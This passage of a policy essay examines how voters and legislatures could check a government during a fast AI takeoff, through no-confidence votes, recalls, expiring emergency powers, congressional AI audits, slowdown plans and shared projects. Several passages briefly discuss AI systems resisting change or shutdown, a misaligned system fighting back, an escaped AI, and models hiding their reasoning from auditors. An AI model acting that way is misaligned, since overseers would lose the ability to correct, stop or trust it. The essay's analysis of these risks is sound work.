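| Orders and budgets | Sign a new order on the first day and change spending in the next budget | Anything officials had already done or bought |
| Laws | Pass a new law, if it has the votes | Companies and agencies that had adapted to the old one |
| Treaties | Withdraw, often after a period of notice | Distrust abroad, and any equipment that enforces the terms |
| Released model weights | Restrict new copies and prepare defences | Existing copies in other people's hands |
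| Military deployments | Withdraw the systems and rebuild human forces | A shortage of experienced people for many years |
| A rival's reaction | Negotiate | The weapons and AI systems the rival had built |
| AI systems that resist change | Shut them down, if that is still possible | Possibly everything |

A new president can easily cancel a predecessor's executive orders. Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Withdrawing from a treaty can take longer. When George W. Bush decided in December 2001 to leave a treaty with Russia that limited missile defences, he had to give six months' notice, which would be two-thirds of a nine-month takeoff.

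A new government could in principle reverse the nationalisation of the AI companies, but selling them can take years. Britain's Labour government took over most of the steel industry in February 1951 and lost power that October. The Conservatives passed a law in 1953 to sell the companies back, but one of the largest was still unsold when Labour nationalised the industry again in 1967.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so a government that allowed the weights to be released can't reverse that decision. A released model matters less as better ones appear, but it keeps any dangerous capabilities it had.

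Automated weapons can be easier to withdraw than model weights if the armed forces still have the people to replace them. An American battalion commander usually has more than fifteen years of service. If a government dismissed a generation of officers because AI could do their work, its successor could not train replacements within a four-year term. Keeping human units alongside the automated ones would be expensive, but it would preserve the next government's option to withdraw the automated ones.

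A national election can't undo a rival country's reaction to the old government's policies. If an American government rushed AI into its armed forces and China responded by doing the same, American voters could reverse only the American deployment. The new president might then think it too dangerous to withdraw the AI, even after promising to do so.

AI systems could resist change because someone designed them to, like the treaty AI in *AI 2027*, or because failed training left them with aims of their own. The slower ending of *AI 2027* assumes that the company can shut down its misaligned system once it has proof. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a variant of the scenario, explores what might happen if the system fought back. A new government's legal powers would then be of little use, because a shutdown order works only if the system, or the people running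 it, can still carry it out.

Most of these problems get worse with time. An agency that has used an AI system for three weeks can go back to its old methods, but after two years it may have lost the staff who remember them. This is one reason the wait between a decision and an effective vote against it matters so much.

### The case for permanent lock-in

The strongest argument that an early decision could last is in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

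Their argument compares such an institution with a human dictatorship. Dictators die, and their successors have other ideas. Officials misread old instructions or stop believing in them. Rebels or foreign armies can overthrow the regime. AI could remove each of these weaknesses:

1. Computers can copy information exactly and repair damaged copies, so the founders' goals need not drift.
2. AI systems that understood those goals could interpret them in new situations. The institution could keep the original systems in storage and consult them if later versions seemed to disagree.
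3. AI could also do the work of the police, the army and the administration, which would leave no human staff to rebel.
4. If the institution controlled most of the world's economic and military power, no outsider could defeat it.

The first step is the most secure. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a file, and each copy has a 1% chance of an error in a given place between checks. If the computer uses the version that most copies share, it gets that place wrong about 0.03% of the time. More copies and more frequent checks can make the risk as small as anyone likes.

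The other steps are much less certain. The second assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend and keep them stable, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The fourth assumes that one government or coalition has overwhelming power, but a lead in AI might be too short or too small to provide it. Finnveden and colleagues also mainly argue that lock-in would be possible, which is weaker than showing that anyone would choose it or succeed. Before their paper appeared, the writer Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history, and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*.

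But lock-in would only have to outlast the next government to defeat an election, not last for millions of years. A committee that a new president can't dismiss, or an army that can't work without one company's AI, could be enough, though either would fall far short of what Finnveden and colleagues have in mind.

Some people in the field now treat reversibility as a goal in itself. The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would do this by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe the aim as a decade of caution in which the whole process stays reversible.

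### Would the successor want to reverse course?

A new president would inherit the old one's powers and decisions. They would probably move quickly against any AI system that was personally loyal to their predecessor. They would be much more tempted to keep a system that obeyed whoever held the office, since parties that complain about executive power in opposition often find it useful once they govern.

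A party might still give up such powers if it expected its opponents to have them later. Suppose a new government would gain 20 from keeping them but lose 50 if the other side won the next election and used them. If each side is equally likely to win, keeping the powers is worth 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −5 to the government, so it should support a law that takes them away from everyone. If the powers also helped it win, reducing the other side's chance to 30%, keeping them would be worth 20 − 0.3 × 50 = 5. A governing party therefore has less reason to give up an AI advantage when that advantage does more to keep it in office.

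The race with other countries would continue after a new government took office. In *AI 2027*, every candidate promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe, so voters who wanted a different policy would have trouble finding a candidate who offered one.

American nuclear policy after the 1952 election is a useful test because the governing party lost just as a new weapon arrived. President Harry Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. Time's *THE ATOM* records that his atomic energy commissioners had split, two in favour, two against and one undecided. By 1952 the government planned to test the first full-scale device on 1 November, three days before the presidential election.

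Some of the government's own advisers wanted to wait. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA among the panel's members. Bush, who had helped persuade Congress to pay for the atomic bomb in 1944, urged the government to postpone the test, which he thought would end the chance of an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test such weapons. He also thought it wrong to hold the test before a new president could decide on it.

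The test went ahead on schedule. The explosion was equivalent to about ten million tonnes of TNT, roughly twice what planners had expected, and destroyed the island where it took place. Three days later, Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, won the election and ended twenty years of Democratic presidencies.

Eisenhower did not reverse the programme. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, seven months after he took office. That October he approved a strategy that relied more heavily on nuclear weapons, partly because they cost less than a large army. The American stockpile grew from about 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 by the end of 1960. The United States suspended nuclear testing in late 1958, six years after the test Bush had wanted to delay, and resumed it in 1961 after the Soviet Union did.

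Eisenhower was willing to change other policies. He had promised to seek an end to the Korean War, and the two sides signed an armistice in July 1953. He also changed civilian atomic energy policy. According to the *Official History of the USAEC* (the Atomic Energy Commission), manufacturers and electricity companies had begun to demand a larger role during the 1952 campaign, and Eisenhower asked the commission's secretary about the idea soon after he won. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors.

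The difference fits the theory fairly well. Eisenhower changed policies where he had promised to or where no rival stood in the way, and he kept the hydrogen bomb, which a rival was also building. But the case has limits as evidence. Few voters had asked him to stop the bomb, since the government had kept most of the details secret, and he may simply have agreed with Truman that it was needed.

Presidents have sometimes given up a dangerous technology they inherited. In November 1969 Richard Nixon, a Republican who had replaced a Democrat, ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. His advisers thought these weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, and that the programme might encourage poorer countries to copy it. A successor could likewise give up some uses of AI if they offered little military advantage or endangered their owner as much as the enemy,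 but it would be much harder to give up the AI system that kept the country ahead.

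## What could give voters or their representatives an earlier say?

Voters or their representatives can sometimes act against a government before the next scheduled election. Other measures limit what a government can do until representatives agree, or slow AI progress so that more elections take place during the takeoff.

| Device | Who can use it | How soon it could work | How someone could misuse it |
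|---|---|---|---|
| No-confidence vote or party revolt | Legislators | Days to weeks | A faction could remove a leader for its own benefit |
| Recall election | Voters, by petition | About eight months, or longer | A rich opponent could pay for the petition |
| Early election | Usually the prime minister | About six weeks | The government could choose its best moment |
| Expiring emergency powers | Legislators who refuse to renew them | Two weeks to a few months | A minority could demand unrelated concessions |
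| Control of the government's AI budget | The legislature | Weeks, if funding is short-term | Legislators could shut down useful systems during a dispute |
| Limits on AI progress | Companies or governments | Only if they agree beforehand | A government could exempt its own project |
| Shared international project | Other member governments | At the project's next vote | Each government could blame the others |

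### Votes of no confidence

In a parliamentary system, the legislature can bring down a government at any time by passing a vote of no confidence. Sometimes a prime minister wins such a vote so narrowly that they have to resign anyway.

On 7 May 1940 the House of Commons began a two-day debate on Germany's seizure of Norway. Labour, then in opposition, had not planned to force a vote, as Ball (2020) explains in *Two days in the Commons Chamber that took Churchill to No.10*. It decided to do so the next morning, after MPs on the government's own side had attacked the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain. He won that night by 281 votes to 200, but 39 MPs who normally supported the government voted against it and another 30 to 40 abstained. Labour then refused to join a coalition under him. He resigned three days after the debate began, and Winston Churchill replaced him without an election.

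Many of the rebels knew things that ministers had not told them. Younger Conservative MPs had joined military units and seen problems that contradicted the government's reassurances, and 16 of those who voted against Chamberlain came to the debate in uniform. In a takeoff, MPs might have no comparable experience of the leading AI project, so they might not realize that they should remove the government, even if they had the power to do so.

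The same thing can happen in peacetime. Andy Burnham became British prime minister on 20 July 2026, about three years before the next general election was expected. After Labour lost seats in May's local elections, more of its MPs called for Keir Starmer to resign (Frayer, *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*, 2026). Starmer resigned as party leader on 22 June, four days after Burnham won a seat in Parliament. A rival to Burnham would have needed the support of 81 Labour MPs (Morning Star, *Burnham to take over as PM within weeks as Starmer finally quits*, 2026). None came forward, and 379 of the 403 Labour MPs nominated Burnham (AP, *Andy Burnham is declared leader of UK's Labour Party*, 2026).

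The local elections gave ordinary voters some influence over Starmer's fate but no vote on his successor, and Labour kept its majority. A party revolt can therefore remove an unpopular leader within weeks and still leave the policy in place. Voters have more say when the government falls and calls an election. James Callaghan's government lost a confidence vote by 311 to 310 on 28 March 1979, and Britain voted it out on 3 May, just over five weeks later.

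The threat of removal can restrain a government even if nobody carries it out. In the starting example, with the election 18 months away, the government's expected loss from misconduct is 21. If MPs could remove it within a month, and misconduct lowered its chance of survival by the same 30 percentage points, the expected loss would rise to about 29. But MPs often protect their own leaders. If, for that reason, misconduct lowered the government's chance of survival by only 10 points, the expected loss would be about 10, and the distant election would be the stronger deterrent.

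Easy removal can also cause instability. Burnham was Britain's seventh prime minister in a decade, and changing leaders during a takeoff could leave urgent decisions to an inexperienced one. Germany reduces this risk by requiring its parliament to elect a new chancellor in the same vote that removes the old one. The vote can take place as soon as 48 hours after the motion, so the procedure can still be fast.

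The United States has no equally quick way to replace its leader. The House can impeach a president by a simple majority, but removal takes two-thirds of the senators present. The House impeached Trump on 13 January 2021, a week after his supporters attacked the Capitol, but the Senate acquitted him a month later, with 57 of the 67 votes needed to convict. From January 2027, Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators to remove Trump. Vance would then become president, so the same party would stay in power, much as it did when Burnham replaced Starmer.

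### Recalls and early elections

A recall lets voters force an election by signing a petition. Americans can't recall a president or a member of Congress, but some states let voters recall the governor. California is a useful example because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters there.

Organisers of a recall of California's governor have 160 days to collect valid signatures equal to 12% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. These must include signatures equal to 1% of the vote in each of at least five counties. The election normally takes place 60 to 80 days after officials have checked the signatures and certified the petition.

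Californians removed Governor Gray Davis by recall in 2003. Organisers began collecting signatures in late March, the state certified the petition on 23 July and the vote took place on 7 October. Arnold Schwarzenegger took office on 17 November, almost eight months after the signature drive began. If organisers had begun on the first day of a nine-month takeoff and moved at the same speed, the new governor would have had just over a month left. In practice they would start later, because people first have to learn what the government has done.

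Both sides can manipulate a recall. Darrell Issa, a wealthy congressman who hoped to replace Davis, spent well over $1 million on collecting signatures. In 2021, Governor Gavin Newsom's allies in the legislature waived a review that could have taken 30 days, which allowed an earlier vote while he looked likely to survive. He won with 62% of the vote.

Early elections can be much faster. A British prime minister can ask the king to dissolve Parliament at any time, and the vote takes place 25 working days later. Rishi Sunak announced an election on 22 May 2024 and lost it six weeks later, on 4 July. But Petra Schleiter and Margit Tavits found in *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing* (2016) that European governments gained about five percentage points of the vote by calling elections when it suited them.

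A government that directed the leading AI project would know about coming breakthroughs and dangers before anyone else, so it could time an early election to its advantage. It could call one just after announcing a cure for a disease, or just before the public learned of a serious accident. Calling an early election doesn't always help the government. Theresa May called one in April 2017 when she was about 20 points ahead in the polls, and lost her majority in June. Early elections would be a better check if the opposition could trigger them, for example with the support of a fixed share of MPs, though a weak opposition could then force repeated elections in the hope of winning one by luck.

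### Emergency powers that expire

Legislators can also restrain a government without removing it, by refusing to renew powers that expire. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed giving a government strong powers for a short time after a terrorist attack and making them steadily harder to renew. He argued that politicians eager to reassure a frightened public might permanently destroy people's freedoms, even though the attack itself would not destroy the government of an established democracy.

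In one version of the timetable, published in The American Prospect, the president could act alone for a week or two while Congress considered the matter. Both chambers would then have to approve the emergency by a simple majority, and that approval would last two months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80% for every extension after that. Ackerman calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator", according to Commonweal.

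The table applies these rules to an emergency that a president declares on the first day of a nine-month takeoff. It assumes that the president's party has 53 senators, as the Republicans did before the 2026 midterms, and that all of them vote for renewal.

| Months since declaration | Majority needed | Senators needed | Opposition senators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Simple majority | 51 | 0 |
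| 2.5 to 4.5 | 60% | 60 | 7 |
| 4.5 to 6.5 | 70% | 70 | 17 |
| 6.5 to 8.5 | 80% | 80 | 27 |
| 8.5 to 10.5 | 80% | 80 | 27 |

Without help from the opposition, the president would lose the powers after two and a half months, with six and a half months of the takeoff left. After January 2027, when Democrats control both chambers, they could let a Republican president's emergency expire after two weeks.

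Under current American law, a president can renew a national emergency every year by giving notice. Congress can end it early only by passing a resolution that the president can veto, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border. In effect, 34 senators can keep an emergency going for as long as the president wants it, whereas under Ackerman's rules 21 senators could end one after six and a half months.

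The rising majority is the most important part of the design. Israel limits an emergency to one year but lets parliament renew it by a simple majority, and the country has been under a state of emergency since its creation. The Roman Republic allowed its dictators to hold emergency powers for at most six months, with no renewal. Ackerman reports that Rome appointed about 90 dictators in three centuries and that none broke the limit. The official who chose the dictator could not choose himself, and the dictator still depended on the Senate for money.

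One objection is that governments would declare more emergencies if the law made it convenient. Ackerman takes this seriously, but thinks the alternative, leaving judges to restrain the government case by case, is too slow. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime detention of Japanese Americans, and Congress did not compensate the detainees until 1988.

A more serious difficulty is that a takeoff might threaten the country's survival, which Ackerman assumed terrorism would not. If the government needed emergency powers to contain an AI system that had escaped, 21 senators could take them away, or threaten to unless they got something unrelated in return. And if the government used its first weeks to train a more powerful model or put AI into the army, those changes would remain after the powers lapsed.

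A president could also try to restart the time limit by declaring a new emergency for each new model. To prevent this, the law would have to treat related threats as part of the same emergency. Even then, it would not affect what the government can do without emergency powers, such as signing contracts with AI companies.

### Giving Congress access to the government's AI

Representatives need to know what the government is doing before they can decide whether to stop it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from 2026, proposes several ways to tell them:

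- Agencies would log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records.
- Software would automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to a court or congressional committee.
- Whistleblowers in national security jobs could speak to Congress.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security.

Forethought argues that AI companies are badly placed to audit how officials use their models, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data about that use. AI itself could be easier to audit than people, because it creates records as it works and often writes out its reasoning. Other AI systems could check both much faster than human inspectors could. That advantage would shrink if models learned to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

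Congress would probably have to pass these rules before a takeoff. Forethought suggests adding them to the annual bills on defence and intelligence, which Congress has to pass anyway. But the defence bill usually passes in December, so rules left out of one bill might be delayed by a year, which is longer than a nine-month takeoff.

*Rapid fire governance*, Jordan Fisher's essay on redesigning democratic institutions for AI, goes much further. Fisher proposes giving every member of Congress AI as strong as the president's, and Congress as a whole as much computing power as the executive branch. Congress's AI agents would see everything the executive's agents did, minute by minute, including their reasoning. If they found unconstitutional behaviour, Congress could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing power. Fisher thinks speed is essential because a month's delay might allow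 as much damage as years of ordinary misconduct.

Inspectors general already watch federal agencies from within and report to Congress, but the president can dismiss them, and Trump dismissed about 17 in his first week back in office in January 2025. The president could not dismiss the automated inspectors, because they would be AI agents working for Congress, but he could refuse to let them see the government's systems.

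Once Congress has approved spending for the year, it can take the money back only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't avoid the veto by giving one or both of its chambers the power to cancel executive decisions on their own. Congress could instead fund the government's AI for only 60 days at a time, much as Ackerman's emergency powers last only two months. Either chamber could then stop the payments by refusing to renew them. The Constitution already sets a similar limit for the army, which Congress can't fund for more than two years at a time.

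Short-term funding would give Congress power, but it would also risk a shutdown of the government's AI every two months. A disagreement over health spending closed much of the federal government for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. If AI ran air defences or benefit payments, a similar dispute could be dangerous. Congress could reduce the risk by funding essential services separately and using short-term funding only for the most powerful systems.

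The threat would also be weaker if the government owned its data centres or earned money from AI companies, because the government would then depend less on new payments. Giving the strongest AI to all 535 members of Congress would give spies more chances to steal it and members more chances to use it in their own campaigns.

### Slowing AI to fit the calendar

A slower takeoff would give ordinary elections more time to work. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for delaying superintelligence, describes the most ambitious way to slow takeoff. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its announcement.

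The 2028 presidential election has a central place in the plan. AI dominates the campaign, and the candidates choose among five approaches, which SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* lists:

- Plan A: slow down through a deal with China that both sides can verify.
- Plan B: lead a coalition of countries against China.
- Plan C: use America's lead to spend more time on safety.
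- Plan D: race to superintelligence with few rules.
- Plan S: shut down the development of superintelligence worldwide.

In Plan A, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the winner of the 2028 presidential election carries out one of the proposed AI plans in 2029, so voters choose the general direction before the most important decisions are made. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that voters' real choice would come even earlier. Every candidate might sound cautious about AI by the general election, so people who wanted a strong policy would have to choose a committed candidate in the primaries, when far fewer people vote.

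If the new president chooses Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. They put almost all of the chips in data centres that both sides can inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. They also agree on a limit to how capable AI may be and raise it together. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal, but the deal would delay it long enough for Americans to vote for president again in 2032 and 2036 first.

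The plan has its own timing problem. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. By that estimate, the takeoff has about an even chance of starting before the president elected in 2028 takes office on 20 January 2029.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that winning the election would be enough, because "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus". The new president would need to reorganise privately owned companies and data centres. Congress would control legislation and funding, the courts would hear challenges, and a formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The plan also allows about three years to get from early prototypes of the monitoring equipment to worldwide enforcement.

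I.J. Good's feedback loop would continue while all of this was happening, so Friedman's objection is strong. It is weaker against the parts of the plan that a president could start domestically, because the Trump administration has already persuaded companies to hold back models without a licensing law. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Even so, the plan's supporters do not expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox put the odds at 5–20%, and Friedman cites individual estimates of 3–15%.

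Friedman would rather start with narrow agreements and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. This could make the slowdown last, but also make it harder for voters to reverse. Under Plan A, each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed, so leaving would be an enormous risk for a later president. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no clear procedure for settling disputes. In one example, the American and Chinese presidents bargain and threaten each other by phone until they agree to ban a type of AI. The public can follow the debate, but American voters can influence the result only through their president.

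A failed slowdown could also leave voters worse off. Chips would accumulate during the pause, and Kokotajlo warns that a later race might start with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. That race could end much sooner, making an election during it even less likely. This is one reason the plan calls for destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down.

AI companies have proposed smaller delays. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but each step would require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or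 what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2, so a lower score is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

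Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to impose waiting periods during which a company could not use a new model to improve future ones (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). For now, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and assumes, for illustration, that a takeoff would involve six more generations of models.

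Six generations also give a rough idea of what the waiting periods could do for elections. If every wait added its full length to a nine-month takeoff, the chance of a presidential election during the takeoff would change as follows:

| Wait after each model | Total delay | Length of takeoff | Chance of a presidential election |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9 months | 19% |
| 14 days | 84 days | About 12 months | 25% |
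| 60 days | 360 days | About 21 months | 43% |
| 90 days | 540 days | About 27 months | 56% |

The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. Still, 60 or 90 days could make a large difference to voters, but 14 days would make a small one.

A company could drop a voluntary limit if a rival got ahead. A law would be harder to ignore, but it could also help the government in office. If the law applied to private companies and exempted classified work, a government with its own AI project could slow its rivals while continuing its own work.

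### A project shared by several democracies

Several democracies could also build the most advanced AI together. If eight countries shared a project and each held an election every four years on an independent schedule, a nine-month takeoff would include an average of 8 × 9/48 = 1.5 national elections. The chance of at least one would be 81%, compared with 19% for a single country.

But each election could change only one member's vote, so its effect would depend on the project's voting rules. The table assumes that the eight members have equal votes and that all their governments support a policy at the start.

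| Votes needed to approve a decision | Members needed to block it | Chance that at least this many hold elections within nine months |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1 | 81% |
| Two-thirds (six of eight) | 3 | 18% |
| Simple majority (five of eight) | 4 | 5% |

The chance that voters would block the policy is lower, because many governments would win re-election and some of their opponents would support the same policy.

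A real project would probably not give its members equal votes. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose learning from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to build a global communications satellite system. They think it may be a better model than the Manhattan Project because AGI, like satellite communication, would have mainly commercial uses.

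Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States began with 61%, and most important decisions needed the support of the largest member plus another 12.5% of the votes. The United States could therefore block any of these decisions but could not make one alone, while a member with 8% could do neither. If an AI project used the same rules, a change of government in Washington could stop a policy, but a change of government in a small country would matter only if other members voted with the new government.

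Intelsat's permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote at 40%. Most major decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members. A member with 40% could block a two-thirds majority alone, but nearly all the others could overrule it.

A veto protects voters only if the project needs approval to continue. If the project could keep training stronger models until a majority voted to stop it, a member that changed its mind would have to persuade most of the others. If each new model needed approval, that member might be able to halt the project by voting no, but it could also block an urgent safety measure or demand money for its vote.

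Voters might find it harder to hold anyone responsible for a shared project, because each government could blame the rest for an unpopular decision. The country that hosted the data centres could also ignore the other members when they outvoted it. To prevent this, the members could spread the data centres among several countries, or design the system to run only with permission from more than one member.
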